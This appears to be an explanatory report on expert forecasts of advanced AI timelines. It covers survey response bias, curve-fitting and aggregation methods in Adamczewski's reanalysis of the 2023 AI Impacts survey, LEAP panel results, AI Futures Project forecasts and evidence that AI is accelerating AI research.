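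The reason is uncertain. People asked to name the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance may pick one quite soon, because 10% sounds small, and then put the 50% year not long after it. Those asked instead for the chance of HLMI within ten years may find the idea outlandish and give a very low number. The fixed-years framing also makes it easy to express strong doubt, by entering 0% three times. If someone gives less than 50% even for the longest period, 40 years, their 50% date has to come from the fitted curve.

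The two framings differ by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. This does not undo the shift, because AI Impacts split respondents between the framings in the same way both times. Any bias should therefore have affected both waves about equally. In 2023, even the framing with the later forecast gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the wait from both framings combined in 2022. The survey is better evidence that researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than it is of any particular date.

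### Who answers, and what their guesses are worth

Most of the 20,000 people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 did not reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. This objection about non-response bias usually concerns the survey's best-known result, that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. It also applies to the survey's forecast dates, as it did to those in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

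Grace first replied that 15% is not low for a survey of this kind. She cited Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

Her evidence about who replied is more useful. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, so safety researchers cannot make up much of the sample. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. Few people seem to have left the survey because of its content. About 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third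 mentions extinction.

Some people refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could say why. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace thinks it is possible but unlikely that around 10% of non-respondents refused because of their opinions. She thinks the effect would be small even then, and a rough calculation supports this. A tenth of the non-respondents would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them gave HLMI no chance by 2047, and the other non-respondents thought like the respondents, the aggregate probability for that year would fall from 50% to about 46%. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption about the other non-respondents, who make up more than three-quarters of the people invited.

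AI Impacts tested that assumption by looking up demographic details of people who had not replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate cannot have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to take part as the average. Since they expect HLMI sooner, a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date than 2047. This was the only bias in the dates that AI Impacts could measure, and it runs in the opposite direction to the one critics claim. Differences of opinion unrelated to demographics are harder to check, and Grace suggests paying some people far more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently.

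Other critics suspect that AI Impacts shapes the survey to suit its funders. Grace answered that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents. She also argued that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the aim were to introduce it. Readers have only her word about the motives, but they can check for slanted wording in the questions, which AI Impacts has published and kept nearly identical since 2016. Any such slant would have been present in every wave, so it could not explain why the forecast dates changed in 2023.

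The most damaging criticism is that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know the technology but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the economic and political forces that affect progress. People without practice can also be careless with small probabilities. In an experiment Grace mentions, Karger and colleagues (2023) showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question. Grace doubts that the effect would hold up widely, and points out that someone who means 0.0001% is more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%.

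She defends the forecasts without claiming that they are reliable. She argues that governments cannot avoid guessing about AI, since a decision to regulate it or leave it alone already rests on a guess, and that the estimates of thousands of informed people are often better than the unspoken assumptions of whoever is in charge. She concedes that the forecasts vary so widely that the typical respondent must be fairly inaccurate, though the average could still be good.

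A larger sample helps when some researchers are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, because their errors partly cancel out, but inviting more people does not remove an error that most of them share. The 1,714 people who answered about tasks and the 774 who answered about occupations came from the same population, yet their answers implied dates so far apart that at least one group must have been wrong by decades.

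## Combining thousands of answers: the 2024 reanalysis

Grace and colleagues used the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI to estimate a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. In December 2024, Adamczewski published a reanalysis of the same answers that gives a single date, 2073. His result differs because he made different choices about how to combine thousands of answers into one forecast.

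An analyst first fits a curve to each respondent's answers and then combines the curves. The result depends heavily on how the curves are combined and little on how they are fitted.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, but the years or probabilities they were asked about depended on the question and its framing. To combine these answers, an analyst needs everyone's probability for the same year, such as 2060. The analyst estimates it by fitting a curve to each person's three points, though the respondents never saw their curves.

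Grace and colleagues used gamma curves, which statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers determine a gamma curve. The scale stretches it along the time axis, and the shape sets its proportions, such as the ratio of the wait for a 50% chance to the wait for a 10% chance.

Suppose a respondent called Dana sees a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 150. Only one shape makes the 50% wait four times the 10% wait, and only one scale then puts the 50% point at 20 years. The resulting curve reaches 90% after about 53 years, not 150. It gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance that HLMI takes longer than 150 years, whereas Dana gave that a 1 in 10 chance.

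When no gamma curve passes through all three points, the analyst chooses a measure of error, called a loss function, and picks the curve with the smallest total error. Grace and colleagues used squared error, which squares the gap between the probability a respondent gave and the one on the curve. Changing Dana's 90% to 99.95% adds 0.0099 to the total. Changing her 50% to 60% would add almost the same amount, 0.01, but would distort her view much less. It would raise the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, whereas the other error raises them from 9:1 to about 2,000:1.

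Squared error never heavily penalises a curve for overshooting the 90% point or undershooting the 10% point, because neither miss can exceed ten percentage points. So the curve with the smallest squared error often matches two points almost exactly and misses the third badly. Adamczewski found real cases like Dana's. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. By his informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In the examples he plotted, the worst-fitting point was always the 10% or the 90% one.

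He recommends log loss instead. If a respondent gave the probability p and the curve gives q, the log loss is −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]. It is smallest when q equals p and, for a fixed p between 0 and 1, grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. Compared with a perfect fit, a curve that gives 60% when the respondent said 50% adds 0.02 to the log loss, and one that gives 99.95% when the respondent said 90% adds 0.44, about 21 times as much. For Dana, log loss would therefore favor a curve that missed all three points moderately over one that matched two and missed the third.

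For his own estimate, Adamczewski replaced the gamma family with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points. Their mathematics is proprietary, a drawback in a project meant to make the analysis reproducible, but he published the fitted curves with his code.

The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski tried both loss functions and several families of curves. He says he does not fully understand why, but suggests that most of the gamma fits were good enough. Averaging also reduces the effect of poor fits. If 15% of the curves were 20 percentage points too high in some year and the rest were right, the average would be only three points too high. The HLMI forecast rises by about two points a year before 2047, so its date would shift by about a year and a half, and errors in the other direction would cancel some of that. The better curves are still useful for estimating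 what a particular respondent thinks.

### From many curves to one

An analyst can combine curves vertically, by taking everyone's probability for a given year, or horizontally, by taking everyone's year for a given probability. The two methods can give very different results. For example, Ben is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2031 or 2032, and Carla is certain that it will arrive in 2089 or 2090. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance that HLMI will arrive in 2031 or 2032 and a 50% chance that it will arrive in 2089 or 2090. Averaging their years gives near-certainty that it will arrive in 2060 or 2061, which both consider impossible.

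*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) shows that averaging experts' quantiles, which in this survey are years, always produces a narrower forecast than averaging their probabilities. Averaging quantiles also did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. But it is useless for this survey, because there is no limit to how late a date someone can give. The respondents whom AI Impacts asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years.

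That leaves three serious candidates: the mean of the probabilities, the median, and the geometric mean of the odds.

Grace and colleagues used the mean of the probabilities, which is simple and works even when some people answer 0% or 100%. Its main fault is that it tends to produce too wide a forecast. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, explain that this happens even if every expert is well calibrated, meaning that things they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Careless answers make it worse. Someone who means 95% can err upwards by only five points but downwards by 95, so random errors pull a high average down and a low one up. On a timeline, this makes the average too high in the early years and too low in the later ones. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that the median does not have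 this problem.

Adamczewski used the median, which is the middle probability in each year. Ana's forecast, for example, gives 10% by 2029, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2090. For 2029, Ben, Carla and Ana give probabilities of 0%, 0% and 10%, so the mean is 3% and the median is 0%. For 2040, the mean and median are both 50%. For 2090, the mean is 97% and the median is 100%. The median curve starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, so it is steeper. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations in the survey.

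He chose the median because it gives the same curve whether the analyst combines probabilities or years. He suspected that this was a theorem and asked readers for a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) had already shown that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions. The 50% date on the median curve is therefore the median of the respondents' own 50% dates. The AI Futures Project, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, used this shortcut for an earlier survey of its own and got 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The shortcut works for the 50% date, but it discards everything the respondents said about their uncertainty.

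Hora and colleagues also found that the median is better calibrated than the mean if the experts are well calibrated and independent. AI researchers are hardly independent, since they read the same papers and follow the same news, and their conflicting answers about tasks and occupations suggest they may not be well calibrated.

The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to extreme forecasts. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. To combine two forecasts, the analyst multiplies their odds, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability. Adamczewski gives this example:

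- **Forecasts of 1% and 10%:** the ordinary mean is 5.5%. The odds are 1/99 and 1/9, and their geometric mean is about 0.034, which is a probability of 3.2%.
- **Forecasts of 0.1% and 10%:** the ordinary mean is 5.05%, almost the same as before. The geometric mean of odds now gives 1.0%.

The ordinary mean barely changed when the first forecaster became ten times more doubtful. This wastes information if people who say 0.1% have good reasons for it, but it usefully limits their influence if they are merely overconfident.

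Some evidence favours the geometric mean. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compares methods on 899 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, using a score based on squared error, where lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean of probabilities 0.138. These differences are small compared with the gap between any of them and a constant forecast of 36%, which scored 0.230. Metaculus users also have more practice with probabilities than most AI researchers, and they can see how their past forecasts turned out.

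The method fails on the survey data because answers of 0% and 100% are common. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of FAOL within 50 years, at least 15% of respondents said 0%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero whatever everyone else thinks. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, and if both are present the result is undefined. Software rounding also adds a bias, because computers can store a number extremely close to 0 but round one equally close to 1 up to exactly 1.

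An analyst could replace every answer below some floor with the floor, and every answer above some ceiling with the ceiling. But no floor is clearly right, and choosing 1% rather than 0.1% greatly changes the result. Grace says in AI Impacts' FAQ about the survey's extinction question that many people who enter 0% or 1% may mean a tiny fraction of a percent. She adds that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. It could, however, largely determine the geometric mean of odds.

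Adamczewski did use floors for one comparison, and found that the mean of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when all answers below 10% are raised to 10% and all those above 90% are lowered to 90%. So the original method works almost as if nobody could be more than 90% sure of anything. He finds that hard to justify in a survey that asks for dates at the 10% and 90% levels.

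### Which method is right?

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right way to combine forecasts depends on why they differ. Suppose one source gives a 30% chance and another gives 80%. If each is correct under a different assumption, and the two assumptions are equally likely, the answer is the average, 55%. If the sources started from even odds and then saw independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives the answer, 63%. If both repeat the same evidence, the answer is the geometric mean of their odds, which corresponds to 57%. Tammet and colleagues confirmed these results in simulations with two sources and yes-or-no questions.

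AI researchers probably differ for all of these reasons. Some expect current methods to be enough for HLMI, and others think it needs a breakthrough that nobody can foresee. If that accounts for most of their disagreement, the mean is the best choice, because one of the two groups is right and a forecast should include both possibilities. The median can leave one out. But if most of the spread comes from careless answers, the median is better, since a wild guess can't move it far.

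The usual way to settle such a question is to see which method has worked best in the past. Taylor and Meng report that studies of electricity prices, wave heights and expert judgements disagreed about whether to average probabilities or quantities, so they recommend using past data to choose the method for each application. They also propose a compromise between the two, with the mix fitted to earlier forecasts. Nobody can do this for HLMI, because it will arrive at most once and there are no past outcomes to test the methods against.

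Which points on the curve a survey asks for may also matter. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, studied how to turn experts' ranges into a single best guess. If the experts report only their 10% and 90% points, in the worst case no method beats ignoring their answers and guessing the middle of the possible range. Asking for narrower ranges can give better results. This finding applies only to quantities with a known minimum and maximum, which the date of HLMI lacks, and AI Impacts also asks for a 50% point. Still, it is at least a reason not to treat 10%, 50% and 90% as the obvious points to ask about.

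### What moved the date from 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski changed the method and also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, reasoning that the two questions describe nearly the same event. More people had answered about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations to give the two questions equal weight.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
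|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for FAOL in his table is 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

Pooling accounts for nearly all of the change in the 50% date. Adamczewski notes that his method and the original give very similar 50% dates when each question is treated separately. Averaging the two original curves with equal weight would also produce a 50% date in the 2070s.

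Pooling explains only part of the 20% date's move from 2031 to 2048. In 2037, the original forecasts are about 30% for HLMI and 10% for FAOL, which average to 20%, so pooling alone would move the date to about 2037. The other eleven years come from using the median.

At the 80% level, the two changes have opposite effects. In 2110 the original curves are at 80% and 50%, which average 65%, so a pooled mean would not reach 80% until much later. The median reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original curve, which no average of the two could do.

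As a result, the combined forecast looks more certain than the HLMI forecast it partly replaces. Its 20% and 80% dates are 55 years apart, compared with 79 for HLMI alone, even though it includes a second set of answers that conflict with the first.

This happens because opinion about FAOL is polarised. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. With such a split, a few changed answers can move the median a long way. If 51 people say 0% and 49 say 100%, the median is 0%. If two of the 51 switch to 100%, the median becomes 100%, while the mean only rises from 49% to 51%. A steep median curve can therefore mean that the majority switches from near zero to near 100% over a short period, not that anyone is confident about when FAOL will arrive.

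The mean has the opposite weakness. It cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents still give a probability of zero, which is why the FAOL forecast does not reach 80% until 2843. That date depends on a skeptical minority and on curves that extend centuries past the longest period in the fixed-years questions, so it is not a considered estimate.

### How far the researchers disagree

Both methods combine the researchers' answers into one curve, but those answers differ from each other much more than the two methods' results do. In Adamczewski's combined sample, the middle half of answers ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and still ranged from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103.

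Some of this spread comes from the way questions were framed rather than from ordinary disagreement, because two researchers with the same outlook could give very different answers if one was asked about tasks and the other about occupations. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. But answers still vary widely when everyone is asked the same question. Among respondents AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

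Grace and colleagues' charts can give a different impression, because they show a narrow 95% confidence interval around the average curve. To calculate it, they drew many new samples from the respondents, allowing repeats, and averaged the curves in each. The interval contains the middle 95% of those averages. It shows how far the average might have moved if a different set of researchers had replied.

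A narrow interval around the average is compatible with complete disagreement. If 500 people say 0% and another 500 say 100%, the average is 50% and the interval runs from about 47% to 53%, although nobody gave an answer in that range. Surveying four times as many people would halve the interval's width even if opinion were just as divided. Grace and colleagues say in a caption that their interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because forecasts had converged. They also drew a random selection of individual curves to give a sense of the range of forecasts. Adamczewski replaced both the interval and the individual curves with a shaded band for the middle half of respondents. He found that a band for the middle 95% would cover almost the entire chart.

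### What to report

Adamczewski rated his confidence that each of his four changes was an improvement. His confidence was very high for showing the range of responses, high for the flexible curves, moderate for pooling the two questions and very low for using the median. He calls the mean of probabilities a reasonable option and says he chose the median only for convenience.

Showing the range is an improvement because it adds information and requires no assumption about who is right. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended his report to readers, and AI Impacts plans to use his code for later surveys. The code is also an improvement, because the earlier analysis relied on a set of files that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order.

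He argues for pooling partly because readers who are given two dates will pick one. He looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but Sarma and colleagues also favor one date in their 2026 report, giving both in the summary but presenting 2047 as the survey's main result. He also points out that Grace and colleagues were already combining the conflicting answers from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, so they had little basis for objecting to combining in principle.

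The pooled date of 2073 may not match anyone's opinion. If one of the two wordings misled people, the dates from the other are closer to what they really think, and 2073 is wrong by decades. By the reasoning of Tammet and colleagues, someone who doesn't know which wording to trust should average the two curves. The averaged curve also reaches 50% in the 2070s, but it gives about a 20% chance by 2037 and has a long tail after 2110. It is a better summary than the median curve because it shows the conflict between the two sets of answers.

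*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post that publicised the reanalysis, concluded that researchers expect advanced AI later than people think. This fairly corrects reports that mention only 2047. But the pooled date is also about forty years earlier than the date for FAOL, so the headline could just as accurately have said that experts expect full automation sooner than they had seemed to.

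Adamczewski suggests summarizing the result by saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. Giving two dates is better than giving one because it shows that the forecast is uncertain. His shortest version, that experts think it is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", is worse because it leaves out the one-in-five chance of an earlier date and doesn't show that a quarter of the researchers put the chance by 2048 above 60%.

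Comparing forecasts with outcomes could reduce some of the uncertainty about methods. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave 33 of the survey's 39 narrower tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. As the outcomes become known, AI Impacts can check whether the mean or the median of the same researchers' answers was more accurate. The method that works best over five or ten years may not work best over fifty, but a test that favored the median would be a better reason to choose it than convenience.

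## Two forecasts of 2026 about two decades apart: an expert panel and the AI Futures Project

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to check later whose predictions about AI came true. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Six months later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks. The project's milestone is in most respects harder to reach, so different definitions cannot be the main reason for the two-decade gap.

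### The panel's forecast

LEAP began in June 2025, and the institute plans to keep polling the panel every month until 2028. The panel includes about 340 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 in the AI industry, 76 in computer science and 68 in economics. It also includes 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves.

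AI Impacts invites new researchers to each wave of its survey. For LEAP, the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see whether individuals have changed their minds. But LEAP's experts are a smaller group chosen for their standing, so the "median expert" depends partly on how many people the institute recruited from each field.

In its survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it did. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with how professionals performed in 2025, so the bar does not rise as people get better tools.

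The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. The dates that the institute published apply only if that happens, so each has to be multiplied by 80% to get an overall chance:

| AGI by | Chance if it comes before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2050 or never. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives, with a median year of 2047 if it does, so their overall chance of arrival by 2047 is also about 40%.

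The last column is approximate because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three experts give chances of 100%, 80% and 40% that AGI comes before 2100, and chances of 30%, 90% and 50% that, if it does, it comes by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the experts who are more confident of AGI this century also expect it sooner, because the same expert is then in the middle on both questions. Most experts' views probably follow roughly that pattern, so the 40% in the table should not be far off.

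Asking whether panelists will agree gives the institute a way to settle whether AGI has arrived, but the vote is hypothetical for any date after the panel closes. Agreement is also an extra requirement, so a panelist who expects the technology by 2045 might give a later year because she thinks her colleagues will argue for a while about whether it counts as AGI.

### A vote share reported as a probability

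An earlier LEAP question also relied on the panel's future opinion, and the institute misreported the answers. In 2025 the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI could outcompete any human software engineer, write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks. In the slow one, AI was a useful assistant that rarely had original ideas. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the share of the panel that would choose that scenario.

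In November 2025, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. The same answer to LEAP's question can also come from different beliefs. Suppose Eva is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of her colleagues will be impressed enough to call it rapid. Felix thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Eva should answer 23%, although she gives the rapid scenario no chance. Felix could answer 23%, the average of the vote shares he expects, or 0%, the most likely vote share.

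A member of the LEAP team defended the design, arguing that the scenarios are too loose to judge objectively which one came true, but that the institute can count votes and therefore reward panelists for accuracy. The institute nevertheless changed its report and announcement in early December to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The forum writer titotal, who helped persuade the institute, suspected that many panelists had misread the question because it was long and complicated, with no reminder at the end of what they were predicting. If so, some gave their own probabilities, and the original wording described those answers better than the corrected wording does. No one can now separate the two kinds of answer. LEAP's team maintained that the error did not affect the report's major findings. titotal recommended asking directly for the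 probability of each level of progress and using separate questions for scoring.

The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. It had AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stall had no lower option. The LEAP team replied that "best matching" covers this case, since such a person would choose the slow scenario as the nearest. That is right, but the 28% then includes both people who expected steady improvement and people who expected almost none.

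The 2026 question about AGI avoids this flaw because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. An answer of 80% is therefore a probability, though it is still about the panel's verdict.

### "AI 2027" and the dates that followed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. That year was already earlier than any of the authors' median dates, though readers often take it as the group's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The others had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and the co-author suggested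 reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

Since then the group's dates have moved later and then earlier. It has also changed the milestones that it forecasts:

- **Automated Coder:** AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
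- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work.

| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
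| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

An "intelligence explosion" is very rapid progress that keeps accelerating because AI is doing the research. Automated coding should come before it, so the move from 2028 to late 2029 was a longer delay than the apparent year and a half. The later reversal was also larger than it looks, because replacing researchers is harder than replacing programmers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Eli Lifland, another author, brought his date forward in the spring by a similar amount to Kokotajlo.

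The group also compared its scenario with what actually happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and by August it was 70–90%.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a simple way to date the Automated Coder. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If U is the uplift today, T the uplift at which AI can replace the engineers, and d the doubling time in months, the wait is

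d × log₂[(T − 1) / (U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift in excess of 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, the growth would reach the target in May 2028.

The evidence for current uplift was poor. A study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. The forecast date depends less on uplift than on the doubling time. With the other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder in May 2029, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027. If the doubling time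 were ten months instead of five, the date would move to early 2030. Nobody has observed enough doublings to be sure that they will continue at any fixed rate.

In August the three authors still disagreed considerably about the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and his interval ended in 2050. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. His forecast was therefore much closer to those of LEAP's experts than the medians suggest.

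### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, changed the group's mind. For the report, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. The main measure is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current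 acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Data on internal models showed much more. Even people close to the subject were surprised, and Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

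However, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. The tests consist of well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the results may not carry over to messier work.

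Outsiders cannot check the 80%. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The attribution matters because progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI's help. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up relative to a steady trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A one-off improvement of that kind does not cause further acceleration. METR thought that causes other than AI's help had probably contributed in late 2025 as well.

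If METR is right about the doubling, individual researchers must be working many times faster, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. Improving methods requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that output depends on the square root of each. Tripling output without extra computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she gets a range of 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

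Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the same steps require a speed-up of less than three times if METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, is nearer the truth and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. This calculation does not allow for discoveries getting harder. Self-reports are also unreliable. In a May review, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because it was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

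The amount of code a company produces is easier to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. His result depends mostly on the assumption that the new code is equally good and concise, because AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones.

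By contrast, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. So a large increase in AI-written code does not by itself show that research has accelerated.

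The company's message soon became less clear. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. The situation may have changed within weeks, or AI may be letting the company release models more often without yet raising the yearly rate of improvement. The October report is better evidence because it refers to measurements, but like METR's, it covers only one company. Anthropic may simply be further ahead in automating its research.

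### From a faster laboratory to 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's report. They estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, roughly what one gets by attributing 80% of METR's increase to AI. That speed-up was five months ahead of the schedule in "AI 2027", though the scenario's other measures had been running behind.

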